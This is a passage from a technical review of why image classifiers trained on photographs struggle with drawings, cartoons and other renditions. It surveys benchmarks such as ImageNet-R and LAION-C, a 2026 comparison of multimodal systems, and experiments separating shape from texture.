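where η is the learning rate and λ depends on the pattern. If one pattern's λ is ten times another's, the network will have learned only 37% of the slower pattern by the time it has learned 99% of the faster one. Lim, Kim and Moon (2026), in *Shortcut Features as Top Eigenfunctions of NTK*, show for linear networks that λ is larger for patterns shared by more of the training images. Such patterns also keep more influence on the output after training has finished, and penalising very confident outputs, a remedy suggested by earlier work, need not remove the imbalance. In experiments with photographs of water birds, 95% of which had a watery background, the patterns with the largest λ came mainly from the background.

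Lim and colleagues find shortcuts in linear networks, while Hermann and colleagues found such models nearly unbiased. These results are compatible because Hermann's team counts reliance on a cue as bias only when it exceeds the statistical optimum, and the lasting influence in Lim's analysis is part of the optimum for the training data. A network can therefore depend on a misleading cue either because the cue helps predict the training labels or because it is easy to learn.

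### Equal scores and different rules

The two-cue learner had only one best pair of weights. In practice, many rules often do about equally well on the training data, so the average loss gives no basis for choosing between them. D'Amour and colleagues call this underspecification. They contrast it with cases where a misleading cue improves predictions during training, such as a skin-cancer network that relied on the ink marks surgeons had drawn around suspicious lesions. The stars and moons are an example of underspecification, because location and shape predicted the label equally well.

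To see how much this matters, the researchers trained a ResNet-50 on ImageNet 50 times, changing only the seed of the random number generator. The copies scored almost the same on ordinary test photographs, averaging 75.9% accuracy with a standard deviation of 0.1 percentage points. On heavily pixelated versions of the same photographs, they averaged 19.7% with a standard deviation of 2.4 points, and a copy's accuracy on the ordinary photographs did not predict its accuracy on the pixelated ones. The researchers also tested the copies on ObjectNet, a set of photographs of objects in varied settings and positions. On average, two copies gave different answers for 51% of these images, compared with 24.5% for ordinary photographs of the same categories.

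An engineer who picks the network with the best ImageNet score may be picking almost at random for performance on unfamiliar pictures. But pixelation lowered the scores of all 50 copies, by about 56 points on average, which is far more than the copies differed from one another. Underspecification can explain why identically trained networks fail differently, but most of this failure was common to all the copies, so its cause must be something they shared, such as the training photographs or the design of the network. None of these tests used drawings, so they do not show how much scores on cartoons would vary between copies.

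### Why data alone cannot decide

More photographs would not remove the ambiguity if shape and texture agreed in all of them. Any set of training images leaves a similar ambiguity about pictures unlike those in the set. For every rule that fits the training images and labels such a picture a tiger, another rule fits them equally well and labels it something else. Averaged over all possible labellings of unseen pictures, no learner does better than chance on them. Mathematicians call such results "no free lunch" theorems, and Geirhos and colleagues cite one to support their statement that "data cannot replace making assumptions".

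The average includes absurd worlds in which labels change at random from one picture to the next. In the real world, some assumptions work much better than others, and a learner generalises well if its assumptions suit the pictures it will see. Researchers call a learner's set of assumptions its inductive bias. Children's preference for shape is one such assumption.

Engineers can build assumptions into a network through its design. A convolutional network would not have learned the location shortcut with the stars and moons, because it applies the same filters across the whole picture. This design may do little for shape, because the early filters cover only small patches. A patch of stripes looks much the same wherever it is, but an outline depends on how distant patches are arranged. A network that had to represent each object as a few large parts in a certain arrangement would probably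 do better on cartoons, and on objects reduced to a few blocks, which toddlers learn to recognise before they are two.

According to Geirhos's team, the usual loss function encourages a network to stop learning once it has found a simple predictor, but a modified one can make it use all the available information. Training a network to generate images forces it to model every kind of variation in them, though this alone does not guarantee that it will classify unfamiliar pictures better. Engineers can also change the training images so that a particular shortcut no longer works.

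Favouring shape can also cause mistakes. A learner that relied on shape above all else would have trouble telling a tiger from a plush toy or from a lioness.

### Do convolutional networks form abstractions?

The theory so far makes image networks look like collectors of superficial cues. Buckner defends a more favourable view in *Empiricism without Magic*. He starts from a puzzle in John Locke, who wrote in 1690 that the general idea of a triangle must be "all and none" of the particular kinds. Every triangle a person sees has definite angles and a definite size, so it is unclear how anyone gets from these examples to an idea that covers them all. Buckner thinks deep convolutional networks show how a mind could form such an idea using experience and general-purpose learning, without innate ideas of particular categories.

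Buckner calls the process transformational abstraction. A convolutional filter responds to one small pattern, such as an edge at a certain angle. A pooling unit then passes on the strongest response among neighbouring filters, so the next layer registers an edge in roughly this place without its exact position or angle. The next layers combine edges into corners and corners into figures, and pool again. After many such steps, two views of the same chair are more alike inside the network than a chair and a table seen from the same side, although in raw pixels they were less alike. Buckner borrows an image from neuroscience in which the categories start out like sheets of paper crumpled into one ball, and each layer helps to unfold them.

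On this account, one representation is more abstract than another for a set of classification tasks if it tolerates more of the irrelevant variation that makes those tasks difficult. Buckner's main example is the chair, which the roboticist Rodney Brooks had used decades earlier to show what machines could not do. By the time Buckner wrote, convolutional networks were finding chairs in cluttered photographs with 50 to 70% accuracy, without being given a definition of one. He also discusses researchers who used a network trained only for object recognition to redraw a photograph of buildings in the style of Van Gogh. They suggested that this worked because the network has to allow for differences in style, as it does for position and size, to recognise what a picture shows.

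Buckner's definition refers to a particular set of tasks, and training rewards tolerance only of the variation that those tasks contain. ImageNet photographs vary a great deal in viewpoint, size and lighting but very little in medium, so a network trained on them can form a real abstraction of "chair" that covers chairs from every angle and still fail on a cartoon or sketch of one. The Van Gogh pictures show that researchers can extract style information from such a network, but not that its classifications are unaffected by style. Buckner limits his claim to natural perceptual situations and accepts that the networks differ from people on some unnatural images.

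van Dyck and Gruber (2020), in *Seeing eye-to-eye?*, tested people and networks on variation that neither was likely to have met before. They showed 65 people 15 photographs of each of seven kinds of primate, and gave the same photographs as additional training to three networks that had already learned from ImageNet. Both groups then had to name the animals in new pictures, some twisted into a whirl and some tinted entirely red, green or blue. On normal photographs the median score for people was 86%, and the networks scored between 76% and 81%. On tinted pictures people still reached 81%, but the networks fell to between 24% and 52%. The strongest twist reduced people to 62% and the networks to about 30%.

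The tint left the animals' outlines in place, so a network that had abstracted away from colour as well as position should have done much better. The evidence is modest because each condition had only 21 pictures, so each picture changed the score by almost five percentage points. Van Dyck and Gruber think people did better because signals in the brain also travel backwards and in loops, but they tested no network with such connections. Differences in earlier experience could also explain the result. Either explanation would support a narrower version of Buckner's thesis, in which convolutional networks do abstract, but mainly away from the kinds of variation that their design or training data provide for.

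### What has to be measured

The theoretical arguments explain how a network could classify photographs almost perfectly and still miss a cartoon, but they do not establish that texture is the cause. The 90% and 99% in the two-cue example are made up, and a real network has thousands of possible cues, many of which have no name. The theory also does not identify which cue is easiest for a given network to extract. A dark outline against a pale sky might be easier than stripes, and then simplicity bias would favour shape. Only tests on trained networks can show which cues they use and how much accuracy they lose on drawings.

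## Scores on drawings, paintings and cartoons

Researchers measure how much accuracy a network loses on renditions by collecting drawings, paintings and cartoons of familiar things, checking the labels by hand and counting how many the network gets right. The best-known collections differ in ways that affect what a score means.

### How researchers built the test sets

PACS, which Da Li and three co-authors published in 2017, is named after its four kinds of picture: photographs, art paintings, cartoons and sketches. It contains 9,991 pictures in seven categories (dogs, elephants, giraffes, guitars, horses, houses and people), so guessing would be right about 14% of the time. Researchers usually take a network already trained on ImageNet, train it further on three of the four kinds of picture, and test it on the fourth. This is easier than testing a network trained only on photographs, because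 a network tested on PACS sketches has already trained on paintings and cartoons from the same seven categories.

In 2019 Xingchao Peng and colleagues used the same design on a much larger scale in DomainNet, which has about 600,000 images in 345 categories. Its six kinds of picture are photographs, paintings, clip art, sketches, infographics and doodles. The doodles come from Quick, Draw!, an online game in which players have 20 seconds to draw a given word.

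Researchers use two other collections to test ImageNet classifiers without further training. Wang, Ge and colleagues (2019) introduced ImageNet-Sketch in *Learning Robust Global Representations by Penalizing Local Predictive Power*. It has about 50 black-and-white pictures for each of the 1,000 ImageNet categories. They searched Google Images for "sketch of" followed by the category name and deleted the wrong results by hand. When a category had too few pictures left, they added flipped or rotated copies.

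ImageNet-R (the R stands for renditions) covers more media but fewer categories. Hendrycks, Dorundo and colleagues (2020) note in *The Many Faces of Robustness* that ImageNet's organisers told annotators to collect "photos only, no painting, no drawings". Hendrycks's team instead looked for renditions, mainly on Flickr, by combining category names with words such as "cartoon", "embroidery", "origami", "tattoo" and "plush object". Crowd workers picked out the correct results, and graduate students then checked every image. The finished set has 30,000 images in 200 of ImageNet's 1,000 categories. The team left out the rest partly because renditions of some things, such as radiators, are hard to find, and partly because nobody can reliably tell a cartoon Norwich terrier from a cartoon Norfolk terrier.

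ImageNet-R includes drawings from ImageNet-Sketch, and *Can Biases in ImageNet Models Explain Generalization?* (2024) describes ImageNet-Sketch as a subset of ImageNet-R in subject matter. A model's scores on the two collections are therefore not independent.

SEVA, which Kushin Mukherjee and colleagues released in 2023, contains about 90,000 sketches of 128 things. People had 4, 8, 16 or 32 seconds to draw each sketch, so the amount of detail varies. A four-second sketch may be only a few strokes, and people disagree about what some of them show. The researchers therefore compared models with people on both how often they named the intended thing and how they spread their guesses over other answers. Models that were closer to people on the first measure were also closer on the second, but even the better models' response patterns differed considerably from people's.

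### Early scores of networks trained on photographs

Hendrycks and colleagues tested a ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet's photographs. It correctly classified 92.1% of ordinary photographs from the 200 categories, but only 36.1% of the renditions. Random guessing among the 200 labels would score 0.5%, so the network still recognised many of the renditions.

Training the network first on the full ImageNet collection, which has roughly ten times as many labelled images, raised its accuracy on renditions only slightly, to 37.2%. A larger network, ResNet-152, reached 41.3%. The biggest improvement came from combining two methods of distorting the training photographs. AugMix blends simple operations such as shifting an image or reducing its number of colours. DeepAugment passes each photograph through an image-processing network after randomly damaging that network's internal workings. With both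 methods, a ResNet-50 reached 46.8% on renditions, and its accuracy on photographs barely fell.

*Characterizing and Improving the Robustness of Self-Supervised Learning through Background Augmentations* (2021) reports that removing or swapping the backgrounds of training photographs also raised accuracy on ImageNet-R, by about two to six percentage points. Its networks were first trained without labels, so the gain may differ for an ordinary classifier. The result still suggests that some of the errors on renditions come from relying on scenery, which a cartoon usually simplifies or omits.

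Wang and colleagues report that on PACS, AlexNet, the 2012 competition winner, scored 87.7% on photographs, 63.3% on paintings, 63.1% on cartoons and 54% on sketches. To make the network rely less on small details, they attached a second classifier to one of its early layers that guessed the label from one small patch of the image at a time. They trained the main network both to give the right answer and to make this patch classifier fail. A version of the method raised accuracy to 64.1% on sketches and 68.3% on cartoons, with a small gain on photographs and without any new pictures. This is some evidence that local details were part of the problem, although most of the gap between photographs and drawings remained.

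Newer networks did much better on PACS. *In Search of Lost Domain Generalization* (Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz, 2020) reports that a ResNet-50 trained in the usual way scored 97.2% on photographs, 80.8% on cartoons and 79.3% on sketches. The paper also tested the network on each of DomainNet's six kinds of picture after training on the other five. It scored almost as well on clip art (58.1%) as on photographs (59.6%), but only 49.8% on sketches and 12.2% on 20-second doodles.

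None of these scores comes with a human score on the same pictures. Hendrycks and colleagues cite a 1988 study in which people recognised things in line drawings as quickly and accurately as in photographs. People would presumably do very well on ImageNet-R, because it contains only pictures that several people had already matched to the label. This selection also makes the test easier than a random sample of the world's drawings, which would include many scribbles like those children drew at the museum kiosk.

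### Accuracy beyond what photographs predict

A network that is better at classifying photographs is usually better at renditions too, so a higher score on drawings may just reflect a generally better network. In 2020 Rohan Taori and colleagues, who had tested 204 ImageNet models under many conditions, proposed a measure that takes this into account. They plotted each ordinary model's accuracy on the standard test against its accuracy on a shifted one, and fitted a curve through the points. The curve gives the shifted accuracy to expect from a model with a given standard accuracy. They called the difference between a model's actual score and this expectation its effective robustness:

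effective robustness = accuracy on the shifted test − accuracy predicted from the standard test

A model on the curve has an effective robustness of zero, however accurate it is. ResNet-152 does better on renditions than ResNet-50, but it is one of the ordinary models that define the curve, so its better photograph score predicts most of its advantage. The ResNet-50 trained on distorted photographs scored 92.0% on photographs, practically the same as the plain ResNet-50, so the curve predicts about 36% on renditions. It scored 46.8%, which gives an effective robustness of about 11 points.

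Subtracting the rendition score from the photograph score can be misleading. Hendrycks and colleagues tested a network trained to withstand tiny, deliberately misleading changes to its input. The gap between its two scores was 43.5 points, smaller than the plain ResNet-50's 56.0, but only because its accuracy on photographs had fallen to 74.9%. It classified 31.4% of the renditions correctly, fewer than the plain ResNet-50. Effective robustness has a similar weakness, because a poor classifier can exceed a very low predicted accuracy. It is best read alongside the accuracy itself.

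Robustness to one kind of shift may not carry over to another. Hendrycks's team trained networks to identify types of business from photographs of North American shop fronts, then tested them on French ones. The error rate rose from 27.2% to 56.7%, and the distortion methods that had helped with renditions made almost no difference. This is consistent with the doubts of Taori and colleagues that training on artificial distortions helps with natural shifts at all, though the ImageNet-R results are evidence against that as a general rule.

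Radford and colleagues compared CLIP with a ResNet-101 that had the same 76.2% accuracy on ImageNet. CLIP scored 88.9% on ImageNet-R and the ResNet 37.7%. On ImageNet-Sketch, CLIP scored 60.2% and the ResNet 25.2%. Because the two models were equally accurate on ImageNet's photographs, CLIP's effective robustness was about 51 points on ImageNet-R and 35 on ImageNet-Sketch. The researchers then fitted a classifier to CLIP's image vectors using ImageNet's labelled photographs. This raised its accuracy on ImageNet by 9.2 points but lowered its accuracy on ImageNet-R by 4.7, so the gain did not extend to renditions.

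### Scores from 2020 to 2025

The table below combines these results with those of two later studies. In 2022, Jiahui Yu and colleagues at Google reported the scores of CoCa, an image-text model that also learns to write captions. The last column comes from *LAION-C* (Li, Klein and colleagues, 2025), which tested people and models on photographs with unusual distortions. All figures are percentages of correct answers, and a dash means these studies give no figure.

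| System | Year of rendition scores | ImageNet photographs | ImageNet-R | ImageNet-Sketch | LAION-C (2025) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50, trained on photographs | 2020 | 92.1 (200 categories) | 36.1 | – | 19.9 (newer training method) |
| ResNet-101, trained on photographs | 2021 | 76.2 | 37.7 | 25.2 | – |
| CLIP | 2021 | 76.2 | 88.9 | 60.2 | 57.8 (after further training on ImageNet) |
| CoCa | 2022 | 86.3 | 96.5 | 77.6 | – |
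| EVA, the best model on LAION-C | – | 89.8 | – | – | 67.5 |
| GPT-4o | – | – | – | – | 54.1 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | – | – | – | – | 50.2 |
| People, average | – | – | – | – | 47.0 |
| People, best | – | – | – | – | 55.2 |

CLIP scores higher on renditions than on photographs, but the two scores are not directly comparable because the tests use different sets of categories. ImageNet-R has 200 categories, chosen so that confusing one with another would be an egregious mistake, whereas the photograph test has 1,000, including many similar breeds of dog. ImageNet-Sketch uses all 1,000, which is probably one reason scores on it are lower.

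On ImageNet-R, the error rate fell from 63.9% for the ResNet-50 to 3.5% for CoCa within two years. The ResNets of 2020 failed on most drawings and cartoons, but the best image-text models have classified most of them correctly since 2021. Error rates this low make the older tests less useful for comparing current models, and Li and colleagues describe recent models' scores on ImageNet-era tests as saturating.

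### When the training data contain drawings

Nearly every picture in ImageNet-R is out-of-distribution for a ResNet trained on ImageNet but may be ordinary for CLIP, so their scores measure slightly different things. ImageNet does contain some renditions, notably of triceratops, since live ones cannot be photographed. But if only 1% of CLIP's 400 million training images were drawings, paintings or cartoons, CLIP had four million of them to learn from.

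Hendrycks and colleagues had already met this problem in 2020 with a network that Facebook researchers trained on about a billion Instagram images, using the hashtags as labels. It scored 75.8% on ImageNet-R, compared with 42.5% for the same design trained on ImageNet alone. Artistic renditions are common on Instagram, so the team concluded that they could not tell whether ImageNet-R was a real distribution shift for this network without looking through its training images. The tenfold increase in ImageNet photographs had added only about one point, which suggests that the kind of image mattered more than the number. But the Instagram collection was also about a hundred times larger than the full ImageNet, so the comparison doesn't separate the effect of the kind of image from the effect of the number.

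A high score on familiar kinds of picture has several possible explanations. The model may have learned what guitars look like in any medium. It may have learned to recognize photographed guitars and cartoon guitars separately, as the two-cue learner with separate weights for each medium did. Or it may have trained on the test pictures themselves, since ImageNet-R and ImageNet-Sketch consist of images that were already online. All three would produce the same accuracy, but only the first would help with a medium that is new to the model. Li and colleagues cite evidence that tests based on a change of style overlap with LAION-400M, a public collection of 400 million captioned web images, but overlap alone does not show how much of the score depends on it.

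The explanation for CLIP's high scores hardly matters to someone who wants software to sort a museum's prints, as long as the prints resemble those in the training data. By Bouchard's standard, however, it makes the scores weaker evidence of generalisation than they look, though they do not show that CLIP is unable to generalise.

These tests also don't measure whether a model can reject look-alikes. ImageNet-R contains plush, plastic and toy versions of its categories, and the correct label for a plush animal is the animal's name.

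### Distortions that are rare on the web

Li and colleagues tried to restore the conditions of the early tests by creating pictures unlike anything in a web collection. They took photographs from ImageNet's test images and distorted them in six ways, each at five levels of intensity:

- Mosaic replaces each tile of the image with another small photograph of similar colour.
- Glitched shifts parts of the image sideways and separates its colour channels.
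- Vertical Lines redraws the image as short, bent line segments that keep the original colours.
- Geometric Shapes covers it with hundreds of squares, circles and stars.
- Stickers scatters small patches of other photographs over it.
- Luminance Checkerboard makes neighbouring squares of the image much lighter or darker.

To simplify the task for people, the researchers grouped ImageNet's categories into 16 broad ones, such as bird, boat, chair and fruit, so random guessing is right about 6% of the time. The full set has more than 130,000 images. To check how unfamiliar the distortions were, the researchers used a standard measure of the distance between two image collections. LAION-C was about 70 from LAION's web images, compared with about 40 for ImageNet-C, an older set of blurred, noisy and otherwise degraded photographs. Images like those in LAION-C were therefore probably rare in the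 models' training data.

In the human experiment, 19 students each viewed 600 images in a darkened booth, giving 11,400 answers in total. Each image appeared for 2.5 seconds, and the student then had two seconds to click on one of 16 icons. The students practised beforehand on other distortions so that they would not get used to the ones in the test. They earned a bonus for each block of images in which they did well.

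People averaged 47.0% across the six distortions. The best of 58 models, a large network from the EVA family, scored 67.5%, and the two vision-language models, GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Pro, scored 54.1% and 50.2%. The "best human" score of 55.2% uses the top participant for each distortion. It combines different people because each student saw only two of the six distortions, whereas each model's score is its own average over all six. Li and colleagues conclude that the best models now match or outperform the best human observers on unfamiliar images, when only a few years earlier people were far ahead.

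The models' lead comes mostly from three of the distortions. The best model scored 98.6% on Luminance Checkerboard and 81.0% on Geometric Shapes, compared with 63.4% and 40.4% for the best person, and it was also well ahead on Stickers. On Mosaic the best person scored 58.0% and the best model 53.6%, and on Glitched they were almost equal. At the highest intensity, the shapes and stickers cover more than 90% of the object, and the researchers suspect that models which still succeed are using bits of visible background. Identifying a boat from a strip of water, for example, uses real information but hardly counts as recognising the boat.

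The conditions also favoured the models in some ways. The leading models had trained on ImageNet photographs from the same collection as the test images, and they had no time limit, while the students had a few seconds and little practice. This does not undermine the result for quick recognition, but people might do better if they could study each picture. The images contain more information than either group used. One large model's average rose from 57% to 88% after the team trained it on photographs with these distortions.

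Li and colleagues also examined whether models and people make mistakes on the same images, using a measure called error consistency. Two observers who are each right 80% of the time will agree on 68% of images by chance, either because both are right (0.8 × 0.8) or because both are wrong (0.2 × 0.2). Error consistency, written κ, measures agreement beyond that level:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

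If these two observers agreed on 84% of the images, κ would be (0.84 − 0.68) / (1 − 0.68) = 0.5. A value of 1 means they fail on exactly the same images, and 0 means they agree no more often than expected by chance. Between people and the tested models, κ reached only about 0.4, similar to what earlier studies had found for older networks. So accuracy had improved greatly without the models' mistakes becoming much more like people's.

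A cartoonist removes detail and exaggerates what is distinctive, while most of LAION-C's six distortions keep the photograph's proportions and hide or break up its parts. Vertical Lines is the closest to a drawing. On it, the best model averaged 58.2%, the best person 55.3% and a ResNet-50 18.8%, but at the highest intensity people did better than every model. LAION-C therefore shows that the best models can classify some kinds of picture they have probably never seen, which makes it less plausible that their high scores on renditions come entirely from familiarity. Because none of the distortions is a cartoon, it does not measure how well the models would classify cartoons in an unfamiliar style.

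### GPT-6 Astra and five other systems in 2026

*Hard Vision, Easy Vision* (Rasheed, Kurpath and colleagues, published 28 September 2026) is a much broader comparison. It tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and five other leading general-purpose systems on 34 visual abilities, using 55 sets of test questions. On the ability it calls visual recognition, Astra came first with 77.0%, and the others scored between 69.6% and 72.7%. The study gives 98.9% for people. This task is probably quite different from the one in ImageNet-R, which would explain why Astra is 22 points behind people here despite the near-perfect scores on ImageNet-R.

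Rasheed and colleagues list all their tests but do not say which ones make up the visual recognition score. They name the two earlier systems they used as a reference for it, Google's Gemini 3 Pro and SEAL. SEAL comes from *V* (2023), by Penghao Wu and Saining Xie, which also introduced one of the listed tests. That test has 191 large, crowded photographs with questions about small details, such as the colour of an object or which side of another object it is on. People answered 98.95% of the questions correctly, which is very likely where the 98.9% comes from.

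SEAL, which searches an image piece by piece until it finds the object it is looking for, scored 75.4% on that test. But Rasheed and colleagues give a reference score of only 61.1% for visual recognition as a whole, so they must have averaged in at least one other test with a lower score. If the human figure comes from Wu and Xie's test alone, the 22-point gap compares Astra's average over several tests with people's score on one of them.

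The identifiable part of the score therefore concerns finding small things in photographs, not recognising things across renditions. The study's list does not include PACS, DomainNet, ImageNet-Sketch, ImageNet-R or SEVA. One of the study's illustrations shows Astra tracing the outline of a tattoo, which is a drawing, but a single example chosen for display is little evidence of how often the system succeeds.

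Rasheed and colleagues also gave priority to tests on which current systems still had room to improve. This is a sensible way to find remaining weaknesses, but it made them less likely to include tests the systems had nearly mastered. If Astra could name almost every cartoon animal, a test of that ability would have been a poor candidate for the study. The score of 77.0% therefore does not estimate how well Astra recognises things in general, and is not evidence either way about cartoons.

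## Experiments that separate shape from texture

A cartoon tiger differs from a photographed one in outline, colour, surface and background, so a low score on cartoons does not show which difference caused the errors. To find out, researchers have made pictures that combine the shape of one thing with the surface of another, and pictures that weaken one kind of cue and leave the rest unchanged.

### The cat with elephant skin

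The best-known of these pictures shows a cat with the skin of an elephant. Geirhos, Michaelis and colleagues (2018) made it for *ImageNet-trained CNNs are biased towards texture* (a CNN is a convolutional neural network). They used style transfer, which other researchers had used to redraw photographs in the style of Van Gogh. An algorithm adjusts an image's pixels until its layout, as measured by a network, matches the cat photograph and its small-scale patterns match the elephant skin. People still see a cat, but a ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet gave "Indian elephant" a probability of 63.9%, and its next most probable labels were a lemur and a black swan.

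The team started with 160 photographs of objects on white backgrounds, ten for each of 16 categories such as bear, bottle, car and cat. They added 48 pictures of textures, three per category. Animal textures were usually patches of skin or fur, while the texture for an object like a bottle was many bottles side by side. They kept only pictures that all four networks classified correctly, so that a wrong answer to a combined picture could not be explained by a failure to recognise one of the original pictures. They made 1,280 combinations from these and excluded from the analysis any whose shape and texture came from the same category.

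Ten people saw each picture for a fraction of a second (the paper gives both 200 and 300 milliseconds), followed by a noise pattern meant to cut short any further visual processing. They then had 1.5 seconds to click on one of 16 icons. The instructions told them that there was no right or wrong answer. The researchers counted only the answers that matched either the shape or the texture, and calculated

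shape bias = shape answers / (shape answers + texture answers)

Among answers that matched either the shape or the texture, the share that matched the shape was 95.9% for people, 42.9% for AlexNet, 31.2% for GoogLeNet, 22.1% for ResNet-50 and 17.2% for VGG-16. Another ten people still gave many shape answers when told to ignore the shapes and click on the texture.

The shape bias formula leaves out answers that match neither cue. Hermann, Chen and Kornblith (2019), in *The Origins and Prevalence of Texture Bias in Convolutional Neural Networks*, tested their own ResNet-50 on the same kind of picture. It chose the shape category 11.7% of the time and the texture category 48.4%, which gives a shape bias of 19.5%, but it gave some other answer to about 40% of the pictures. A high shape bias therefore doesn't mean that a network usually names the shape correctly. The size of the bias also depends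 on how researchers combine the conflicting shape and texture. When Geirhos and his co-authors cut textures out along an object's silhouette instead of using style transfer, the networks' preference for texture was weaker.

### Swapped surfaces and glass figurines

*Deep convolutional networks do not classify based on global object shape*, a 2018 paper by a second group (Baker, Lu and colleagues), reported a less clear pattern. The group filled 40 silhouettes with surfaces from other objects, producing images such as a teapot with the dimples of a golf ball and a camel with zebra stripes. VGG-19's first choice out of 1,000 labels matched the shape for five pictures and the surface for four. It matched neither for the other 31, including an aeroplane covered in otter fur, which it labelled a hatchet.

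Shape counted for more with manufactured objects than with animals. VGG-19 gave the shape's label a higher probability than the surface's label for 14 of 20 manufactured objects, but for only three of 20 animals. The researchers suggest that training rewards relying on surface more for animals, because leopards' coats look much alike while a sofa can have any fabric. Animals also take many poses, which makes their outlines less reliable. If either explanation is right, tigers are a hard case for such networks.

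Baker's team then used photographs of 20 glass figurines, which have the shape of an animal or object but none of its usual colours and textures. Neither AlexNet nor VGG-19 put the right label first for any of them. VGG-19 had the right label among its top five for a shark and a grand piano, but failed on five more glass pianos. Its first choice for a glass tiger was "Egyptian cat", but it gave the same answer, with higher probability, for a glass elephant, so the tiger result is weak evidence that it recognised a cat's shape.

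The networks did no better on outline drawings. Neither ranked the correct label first for any of 40 outlines, and VGG-19 ranked "envelope" first or second for 14 of them, probably because a white picture with thin black lines resembles a photographed envelope. The boy who learned words only from solid objects could name outline drawings at 19 months. VGG-19 did better on solid black silhouettes, ranking the correct label in its top five for 20 of 40. When the researchers coloured the same silhouettes red, that number fell to nine, and the network's guesses for a red cannon included "fire engine".

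Black silhouettes contain only information about form, so VGG-19 must have used some of it to recognise half of them. A final experiment tested whether the network used the overall shape or its details. When the researchers disrupted the overall shape but kept the local features, people's accuracy dropped to 28%, while the networks gave the same labels as for the intact shapes. When the researchers instead made small changes along the contour, people had no difficulty, but the networks gave no correct answers. Baker and his co-authors conclude that the networks had access to local pieces of contour but not to their overall arrangement.

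### What produces the preference for texture

Geirhos and colleagues suspected that classifiers relied on texture because of the photographs they were trained on. To test this, they restyled each ImageNet picture to look like a painting chosen at random from a collection of 79,434, so that texture no longer predicted the label. A ResNet-50 trained on the restyled pictures had a shape bias of 81%, compared with 22% for one trained on the original photographs.

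To check that the repainting had removed the local cues, the researchers used networks that process only small patches and ignore how they fit together. With patches nine pixels wide, a network trained on photographs had the right label among its top five for 70.0% of photographs, but one trained on repainted pictures did so for only 10.0% of repainted pictures. So tiny fragments are largely enough to classify ImageNet's photographs, but not the repainted versions. The full ResNet-50 transferred much better from repainted pictures to photographs than the reverse. Its top-five accuracy was 82.6% on photographs after training on repainted pictures, but only 16.4% on repainted pictures after training on photographs.

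Hermann and colleagues tested whether texture is inherently easier than shape for convolutional networks to learn. They trained AlexNet and ResNet-50 directly on pictures with conflicting cues. The correct answer was the shape in one version of the task and the texture in the other. Some of the pictures showed a large letter built from small copies of another letter, which made the two tasks equally hard in principle. The networks learned the large letters at least as accurately as the small ones. Like the restyling experiment, this shows that the design of these networks does not prevent them from using shape.

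Classifiers rely on texture partly because of a routine step in training. Engineers usually crop each photograph to a random piece, sometimes as little as 8% of its area, and enlarge that piece to full size. The piece may show a tiger's stripes but not its outline. When Hermann's team always used the centre of the picture instead, ResNet-50's shape bias rose from 19.5% to 28.4%, though its accuracy on ImageNet fell from 76.6% to 70.7%.

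Distorting the colours of some training photographs, blurring them and adding noise also raised the shape bias, and the effects added up. Together with larger crops and longer training, these changes brought the shape bias to 62.2%. Accuracy on ImageNet fell to 71.1%, and accuracy on the drawings in ImageNet-Sketch rose from 22.4% to 30.5%. But accuracy on the drawings had already reached 30.9% when the shape bias was 48.7%, so the later increase in shape bias did not improve it.

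The training objective and the network's design mattered less. SimCLR, which trains a network without labels to recognise distorted versions of the same picture, gave a shape bias of 37.0%. Ordinary training with labels and the same distortions gave 40.4%, so the distortions probably explain most of SimCLR's advantage over the usual 22%. Replacing convolution with attention, which weighs distant parts of the picture against one another, gave a shape bias of 20.2%, close to the 23.2% of a comparable ResNet. A network with loops resembling those in the brain scored 36.7%, more than double the score of the simplest related network, but it still classified by texture most of the time. This only weakly supports van Dyck and Gruber's idea that such loops explain why people do better on unusual pictures.

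The researchers also looked for shape information inside the networks. They froze a ResNet-50 trained on photographs and fitted a simple classifier to the output of its last convolutional stage. This classifier identified the shape category of a conflicting picture 66.2% of the time and the texture category 80.9%, compared with 6.25% for guessing. In AlexNet's convolutional layers, shape was easier to read out than texture. Both networks lost some shape information in their last steps before the answer. That fits Buckner's view that convolutional networks form real abstractions, though a network can represent a shape without basing its answer on it.

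### Removing one cue at a time

By 2025 many researchers took it as established that convolutional networks are biased towards texture. *ImageNet-trained CNNs are not biased towards texture* (Burgert, Stoll and colleagues, 2025) disputed this and raised three objections to the test Geirhos and colleagues had used. First, the supposed textures also contain colour and bits of shape, as in a picture of many bottles. Second, style transfer spreads the texture over the background as well as the object, so the texture fills more of the picture than the shape does. Third, the icons people clicked on were silhouettes, which may have drawn their attention to shape.

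The last objection applies only to the human score, and probably explains little of it, because the toddlers who extended the name "dax" by shape had no icons to prompt them. The other two objections could account for much of the networks' apparent preference for texture.

Burgert's team weakened one cue at a time and measured how much accuracy was left. They cut each picture into a three-by-three grid and shuffled the pieces to disrupt its overall shape, then used a six-by-six grid to break up the shapes of parts as well. They reduced texture with a filter that smooths surfaces but mostly keeps edges, and removed colour by converting pictures to greyscale. Twenty people and a range of networks classified the same 800 photographs from 16 categories. The people saw each picture for 200 milliseconds and chose from written names instead of icons. The table gives accuracy on the altered pictures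 as a percentage of accuracy on the originals.

| | Overall shape disrupted | Local shape disrupted | Texture reduced | Colour removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 96.5 | 76.3 | 97.9 | 99.9 |
| ResNet-50, basic training | 83.2 | 27.6 | 79.5 | 92.4 |
| ResNet-50, modern training | 94.3 | 61.8 | 86.7 | 94.8 |
| ViT (a network built on attention) | 93.0 | 63.6 | 92.1 | 97.7 |
| CLIP | 95.9 | 75.8 | 94.9 | 98.4 |

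Shuffling small pieces of an image leaves the texture inside each piece intact, so a network that recognised things by texture alone should have kept most of its accuracy. But the ResNet-50 with basic training lost almost three-quarters of its accuracy. It lost only a fifth when the researchers reduced the texture. They conclude that such networks rely mainly on local shape, and that better training reduces this reliance.

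### Why the two methods disagree

Pictures with conflicting cues test which cue a network follows when both are present, while suppressing a cue tests how well the network manages without it. A network can be completely biased towards texture by the first test and still hardly need texture by the second. The learner in the earlier two-cue calculation would follow texture in every conflict, so its shape bias would be zero, but it would still be right on 90% of pictures with no texture, compared with 99% of ordinary photographs.

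The two teams also define shape and texture differently. Geirhos and colleagues define a texture as any region whose statistics stay the same from place to place, even if it consists of many small objects. Burgert and colleagues treat the contour of each small object as local shape. A network that recognises a bottle by the curve of its neck would count as following texture in the first study and shape in the second.

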